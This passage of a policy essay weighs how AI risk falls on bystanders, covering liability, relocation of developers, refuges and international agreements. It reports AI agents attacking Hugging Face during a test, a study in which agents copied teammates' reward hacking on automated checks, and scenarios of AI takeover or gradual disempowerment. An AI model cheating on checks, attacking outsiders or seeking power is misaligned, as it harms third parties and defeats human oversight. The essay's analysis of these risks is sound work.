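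The benchmark doesn't measure how much damage the cheating does, or how much of it falls on outsiders. Many of the counted runs might harm only the user, or nobody. Faisal reports wide margins of error, from 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and adds that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. The ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

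A low score on ordinary tasks doesn't rule out a rare and serious failure either. OpenAI's newest models had the lowest scores, but earlier OpenAI models caused the incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia. The large differences between models in the table are still good evidence that a bystander's risk depends on which models other people use.

Other people's agents may change how a careful user's agent behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat offered little protection, as 34 percent of agents still cheated. These agents were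 cheating on automated checks, so the results don't show that attacks on outsiders would spread as easily.

Nobody has a reliable count of how often AI systems in everyday use harm people who did not choose them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and rates 3.4 percent of them severe. The reports are unverified, and because they come from users, they would miss harm to a bystander who never learned that an agent had caused it.

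### Whether liability can stand in for consent

The law often lets people do risky things without asking everyone they might hurt, provided they pay for any damage. In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed contrasted two ways of protecting what a person owns. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must get the owner's consent and pay the owner's price. Under a liability rule, they may take or damage it without asking, but must then pay what a court decides it was worth.

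A liability rule avoids the holdouts that make unanimity slow, and it gives developers a reason to take care because they may have to pay for the harm they cause. It resembles Nozick's proposal to allow pollution and compensate the victims. But victims receive the amount a court sets, even if they would not have agreed to the harm at any price.

Third parties have one advantage over users, because they never accepted terms of service that might limit what the company owes them. But to win an ordinary negligence case, they usually have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused their loss. American courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial. An AI agent can't pay damages itself, and Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) describes the law as unclear on whether OpenAI's agents count as an extension of the company. A court could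 avoid that question by asking whether OpenAI had contained its tests properly.

Claims are harder still when the victim lives abroad. An Australian could sue OpenAI in Australia, but might then need an American court to enforce the judgment against property in the United States. American states generally enforce foreign awards of compensation, but not foreign fines. The best-known pollution precedent is also discouraging. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State during the 1920s. The farmers couldn't get an adequate remedy in the ordinary courts, so Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration. The tribunal, which could rule only because both governments had consented, finally ordered permanent controls on the smelter in 1941.

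Liability also works badly when the damage exceeds what a firm can pay. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Suppose a developer is worth 2 billion dollars and wants to run a test with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 100 billion in damage. The expected harm is 100 million. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only 2 million, and it would save money by rejecting a 10 million dollar safeguard that removed the risk completely.

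Governments can deal with part of this problem by requiring insurance. American nuclear operators must buy cover and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, which together provide roughly 16 billion dollars. Insurers can also refuse to cover careless firms. But they would have trouble pricing a kind of AI accident that has never happened, and somebody else bears any damage above the insured limit. Insurance matters little for the incidents of 2026, because the developers could easily afford to pay for them.

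### Developers that move

A developer facing strict rules can also relocate. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had no testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, and the governor suspended the tests about a week later. Uber had obtained a California permit by then, so Arizona's leniency was not necessarily to blame.

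Arizona's government reacted quickly to a death on its own roads. A state that hosted a developer of AI agents would have less reason to react if the victims were in Australia, just as a Brazilian mayor had less reason to stop sewage that would soon flow out of the county.

A government can limit relocation by applying its rules to every developer that sells to its residents, wherever the developer is based. The European Union's AI Act does this, and the ozone treaty's trade limits worked similarly. Such a law is much weaker against a group that sells nothing and gives its model away. The law also has to cover what developers do before a sale, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

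### State or federal rules in the United States

Americans disagree about whether a federal AI law should override state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal state laws by order.

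Congress had still not settled the question in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer, described three major proposals that would each create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. One, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had circulated a bill in Congress that would override some state laws, but that the company said after criticism that it would rewrite the wording.

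Supporters of an override can argue that one state's rules affect people in others. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each state, so a rule that California passes may change what people in Ohio can use and what they pay for it. Ohioans have no vote in California, so any harm to them is an externality, like soot from a neighbour's chimney.

Defenders of state laws can reply that the agents cross state lines too. If Texas let developers test agents carelessly, Californians could be among the victims. A federal law that barred California from acting but set no adequate standard would leave them exposed. Depending on its wording, such a law might also end lawsuits like Bonta's, which rely on state law.

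The Supreme Court faced a similar conflict over water in *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987). Residents of the Vermont shore of Lake Champlain had sued a paper mill in New York. The Court held that the federal Clean Water Act barred them from using Vermont's nuisance law against the mill but allowed them to use New York's. Their protection therefore depended partly on a state where they couldn't vote. A similar rule for AI would work fairly well while the developer's state was strict, but it would give developers a reason to move to a lenient one.

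Both spillover arguments favour a federal decision, but they support different kinds of law. Harm that crosses state lines supports a national minimum that states may exceed. The burdens a strict state imposes on others support a national maximum, but only if they outweigh the protection those others receive. If California made OpenAI contain its tests better, people in Ohio and Australia would also be safer. Australians, however, cannot vote for California's legislature or for Congress, so they would need an international agreement to have any say in the rule.

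## Whether anyone could escape a catastrophe caused by AI

The victims of the 2026 incidents could mostly find and repair the damage. Many researchers fear a far worse accident, in which an AI system kills people everywhere or takes away their control over their own future. If that could happen, a family that has never used AI is in as much danger as the engineers who build it, and exit fails more completely than it does for rivers or guns. The argument rests on four claims:

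- Someone could build an AI system able to kill or disempower people all over the world.
- Neither distance nor refusing to use AI would protect anyone from it.
- One careless developer would be enough, however careful the others were.
- Nobody could stop the harm once it had begun.

If all four claims are true, an agreement that leaves out a single capable developer may be worth very little. But each claim has serious critics, and if any one of the claims is false, some kinds of exit or partial agreement would still be useful.

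### How it might happen

The best-known scenario is a sudden catastrophe in which AI systems improve themselves until they far surpass people, then pursue goals that conflict with ours. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces the argument to the ideas that a very capable system could have almost any goal and that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's point that people consist of useful atoms and depend on resources that such a system might use for something else.

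In a slower scenario, without any rebellion by AI, firms, armies and governments replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, until people have no wages or bargaining power left to influence anything. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment and argue that it could result from many institutions each drifting a little further from human control.

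Chin acknowledges that arguments for a sudden takeover seldom explain how it would physically happen. His own example, in which an AI makes bioweapons and drones, comes from a work of fiction. One reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without predicting a single move. That is a fair answer about planning, but an AI, unlike a chess champion, would also need things like laboratories, factories and electricity to win. Much of the disagreement is about how hard it would be for an AI to get them.

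### What experts estimate

The most careful recent figures are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered once assuming that AI progress would be slow until 2030, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and once assuming that AI would match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

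| Deadline | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the lowest figure for 2100, a 2 percent chance of losing 10 percent of the world's population (about 800 million people), amounts to 16 million expected deaths.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 5 percent. The average was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high answers. An earlier forecasting tournament produced an estimate of about 3 percent for the chance of extinction from AI this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

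Some people inside the leading companies are far more worried. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said his company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also said at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) mentions that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said about 50 percent, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

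The individual estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from under 0.01 percent, from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These numbers should not be read as precise, because nobody has a record of predicting human extinction correctly and people define the catastrophe differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at 10 to 20 percent, while *The three main doctrines* puts it at 50 percent. Estimates also depend on who is asked. The organisers of a Harvard event on the subject surveyed the audience before it began, and the average answer was about 50 percent.

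The surveys show that many people who know the field believe there is a real risk, but they don't establish that it is 5 percent rather than 0.5 or 30 percent.

### The argument that the threat is illusory

Some critics think these estimates reflect a shared story more than a danger. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. A company does benefit from being seen as both the source of the danger and the protection against it. This is a good reason to discount what chief executives say, but it doesn't explain why researchers have resigned over the risk or why critics with nothing to sell also worry.

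A better argument is that intelligence alone achieves less than the story assumes. In 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but which nobody treated as a separate species with plans of its own. Klainerman, a mathematician, doubts that programs improving their own code demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others.

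Kapoor and Narayanan have since taken the technology more seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani wrote that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. AI may discover drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a better way to run them. The three also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

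This is persuasive about medicine, law and most of the economy, but less reassuring about attacks. Someone spreading a virus doesn't wait for clinical trials, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it worked. Physical obstacles do slow attackers. Chin notes that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and that the sender had expert knowledge and sophisticated equipment. AI can supply some of the knowledge, but researchers disagree about how much that helps someone who lacks the equipment.

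Slow adoption would also give people time to notice trouble. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about this, with some members expecting smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least 100 billion dollars in damage.

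### Whether one careless developer is enough

When the risk depends on the weakest link, an additional AI developer endangers everybody only if it is both capable and careless. A small company with a poor safety record can't destroy civilisation with a chatbot that is years out of date, so only a few developers matter at any moment. Careful developers with stronger systems might also detect and contain a weaker system that escaped.

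Chin classifies loss of control as an "internalized" risk, meaning one that falls mostly on the people directly involved. He contrasts it with the carbon emissions of data centres, which he counts as a spillover. This classification is hard to reconcile with his own scenario, which ends in human extinction, because almost none of the people killed would have helped to build the AI.

Whether anyone could limit the damage afterwards depends on the kind of failure. Chin's safeguards against a sudden takeover, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research, apply mainly before it happens. By definition, people could do little about a system that could outwit everyone trying to stop it. Defences could work very well against lesser failures. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks. It could include power stations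 that staff can run by hand, hospitals that can work without a network, and stocks of protective masks.

If ten developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of releasing something catastrophic, the total risk is about 10 percent a year. Defences that stop nine out of ten such releases would cut it to about 1 percent. Persuading every developer to become ten times more careful would achieve the same, but a country can build many of its defences without anyone else's consent. Defence is therefore a more promising substitute for agreement than moving, though it doesn't help against dangers that the defenders haven't imagined or can't match.

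### Islands, Mars and other refuges

Isolation has protected people from catastrophes before. In 1918, American Samoa closed its harbour to influenza and recorded no deaths from it, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. In 2020, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland as the best island countries for refuge from extreme pandemics. If somebody used AI to make a contagious virus, an island that shut its borders in time might survive. But an attacker could release the virus in several places at once, and most islands import fuel and medicine.

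An island would protect people far less from an AI that was looking for them or for resources than from a disease, which cannot plan a way around a closed harbour. An AI that could build drones could come after the survivors to take the island's land or to keep them from switching it off.

The same reply applies to Mars, according to a much-repeated story about Elon Musk, founder of the rocket company SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind. Musk described Mars as an escape from overpopulation and other dangers, and Hassabis said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) cites a version from the website Futurism, which goes back to a *New York Times* report of December 2023 and in which a basic flaw in the plan left Musk speechless.

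In an earlier account, published by Maureen Dowd in *Vanity Fair* in 2017, the two men were talking at SpaceX's factory near Los Angeles. Musk himself brought up rogue AI as a reason to have a refuge on Mars, and Hassabis, amused, answered that AI would simply follow people there. The accounts differ on whether Musk had already thought of the danger but agree on Hassabis's reply.

Moving to Mars might not protect people from a catastrophe caused by AI, because a settlement there would need computers to keep its air breathable, and a radio message from Earth could reach those computers in about 3 to 22 minutes. A self-sufficient settlement might outlast a plague or a nuclear war on Earth, but none exists, and building one could easily take longer than the decades that most of the forecasts cover.

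A national ban on developing AI would prevent accidents by the country's own developers, so it would matter most in the United States and hardly at all in a country with no AI developers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought a major disaster was most likely to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Banning the use of AI in a country's power grid would prevent such errors there, but foreign AI agents could still attack the grid.

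A community that lives without AI would avoid mistakes made by AI systems it might otherwise have used, dependence on a few providers, and chatbots that flatter or radicalise its members. It might also cope better than a city if networks failed. But it would still breathe the same air as everyone else and rely on the outside government to protect its land.

| Refuge | AI errors in local services | Cyberattack | Engineered disease | AI hostile to people everywhere |
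|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote island | No protection | Little | Good, if it closes in time | Very little |
| Self-sufficient Mars settlement | No protection | Little | Good | Very little |
| National ban on building AI | Little | Removes attacks by home-built AI | Removes the part due to home-built AI | Removes the part due to home-built AI |
| Community without AI | Good | Good, if it needs no outside network | Little | Very little |

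### Whether competition wears down those who abstain

Even if nothing attacked a group that gave up AI, its rivals might grow much richer. Suppose two countries start with equal incomes, and AI lets one grow by 10 percent a year while the other grows by 2 percent. After 20 years, the first is about four and a half times as rich as the second. It can pay for a much larger army, and its citizens can outbid the second country's citizens for land.

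In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, an essay that defends self-chosen communities, says democracies would be foolish to restrict AI research unilaterally while autocracies carry on. It mentions Ukraine's use of an AI-powered drone in 2025 as a sign of what democracies might lose by holding back.

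The argument is strongest for countries that may have to fight and much weaker for small communities inside a peaceful state. The Amish have refused many technologies for generations, yet they number about 400,000 in North America and their population roughly doubles every 20 years. They can abstain safely because the United States, which does use those technologies, defends them and enforces their title to their farms. A community without AI would depend on its neighbours in the same way, and gradual disempowerment would remove the human control over government that this protection relies on.

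### AI safety as a global public good

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) compare AI safety to a stable climate and the eradication of disease, and warn that companies and countries may free ride on one another's safety work.

Suppose a safeguard costs 20 and prevents expected harm of 100 worldwide, of which 2 would fall on the developer and 25 on the country where it is based. The developer won't pay for the safeguard, but its government gains 5 by requiring it. If the safeguard also slows the country in a race with a rival, and the government values its lead at 10, requiring the safeguard leaves it 5 worse off, so it will probably do nothing. If the rival accepts the same safeguard, neither country falls behind, and requiring it is worthwhile again. An agreement can therefore make each side willing to adopt a safeguard that would have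 been in its interest without the race.

Blomquist and colleagues find that safety work involves all three ways of combining efforts that Hirshleifer and Barrett described. Common standards need contributions from many countries. Basic monitoring is only as good as its weakest point. A breakthrough in proving that a system is safe would need only one successful team, provided others could use it. Countries that disagree about nearly everything else could still share such a breakthrough.

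Sharing safety research has its own risk, because such research often makes AI more capable. A method for understanding how a model works may help a developer control it, but may also help a rival build a stronger one. Blomquist and colleagues call this the safety-capability paradox, and it gives governments a reason to keep some safety research secret.

They also warn that calling safety everybody's responsibility may let the responsible parties off too lightly. Most of the risks may originate in a few countries, while poorer countries fear that safety rules will slow their development without giving them any say. They propose starting with local and national rules and extending them, as happened with aviation and nuclear power. This approach is sensible for accidents that people survive, such as the one at Three Mile Island, which led to safer American reactors.

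### The attempts at agreement so far

In March 2026, before that year's worst incidents, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House. They judged binding global rules close to impossible. The United States sees no reason to let a treaty constrain its industry, and China can't accept inspections that would open its companies' models to outsiders. Wilkinson and colleagues expected rapid progress only after a crisis, as when the Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety and the 2008 crash led to new banking rules.

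They therefore want governments to prepare now. Diplomats would draft treaties, including red lines that no AI may cross. National AI safety institutes would get the authority to act in an emergency, engineers would build ways to shut models down, and rivals would set up private channels like the Cold War hotline. This is good advice for any crisis that leaves governments functioning. But it relies on the first warning being bad enough to frighten governments yet mild enough to survive, and nobody can ensure that it will be.

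The attack on Hugging Face in July was a small test of their prediction. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must slow down. As a first step, he promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, according to *Who Can Say No?*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work at the frontier. The attack may have helped change what people said, but five months later it had not produced a binding treaty.

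On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Prompt alerts could still help, as OpenAI's 84-day silence towards Australia showed. But the agreement leaves out both leading AI powers and one of the three companies with the strongest models.

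Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. The UN can give countries without AI companies a hearing that the Paris Call doesn't, but it can't compel the countries where those companies are based. A framework that needed everyone's consent could end up as weak as the Paris Agreement on climate.

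In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and to pause advanced AI development. According to the magazine *Reason*, Casar later prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither measure is law. If enacted, either would affect the whole world because so many leading developers are American, but developers elsewhere could continue their work.

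The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that such bans are futile because many nations would never give up AI while their adversaries advance it. He thinks a global regulator would be unwise as well as unworkable, and prefers constant communication, informal norms and many overlapping institutions, much as Ostrom did for the climate. His argument is strong against a country stopping alone, but weaker against limits that rivals adopt together and can check. He also wrote before the heads of the leading companies began asking for a slower pace.

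### How few would have to agree

An agreement on AI could start with far fewer parties than one on carbon. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. The governments of the United States and China could therefore regulate nearly all frontier development. Even the ozone treaty had to cover more producers. An agreement between the two governments would fit Somin's proposal for a deal among a few major powers.

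A few other countries have leverage because one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. It argues that stopping the race requires every relevant company and government to take part, but for now there are only a few of them.

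Governments can also act quickly when they want to. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That order protected an American advantage but did nothing to stop a foreign developer from building similar models.

A short list doesn't guarantee an agreement. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from space, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a dangerous model or streaming films.

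The list is also likely to grow. If the three American companies stopped at today's level with their closest followers six months behind, the followers would have to stop too six months later, or the pause would only change who was in front. If the Chinese developers joined at the start, the pause could last until the next group caught up. Each time computing gets cheaper, more groups can reach a given level. And once a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, no treaty can recall the copies, so an agreement has to cover such a model before its release. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is partly why they emphasize resilience so heavily.

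*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* concedes that AI may need a global monitoring body, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, but says that body should do nothing else. It argues that feminists who tried to use nuclear inspectors to reform Iran would get a nuclear Iran and no reform. A narrow mandate is probably the best compromise available to exit-based pluralism, because communities could still differ about schools, worship and shop hours. But it can still require strong powers. Inspectors would have to enter data centres and decide which research counts as dangerous, and a community that rejected their judgement could not escape it by moving.
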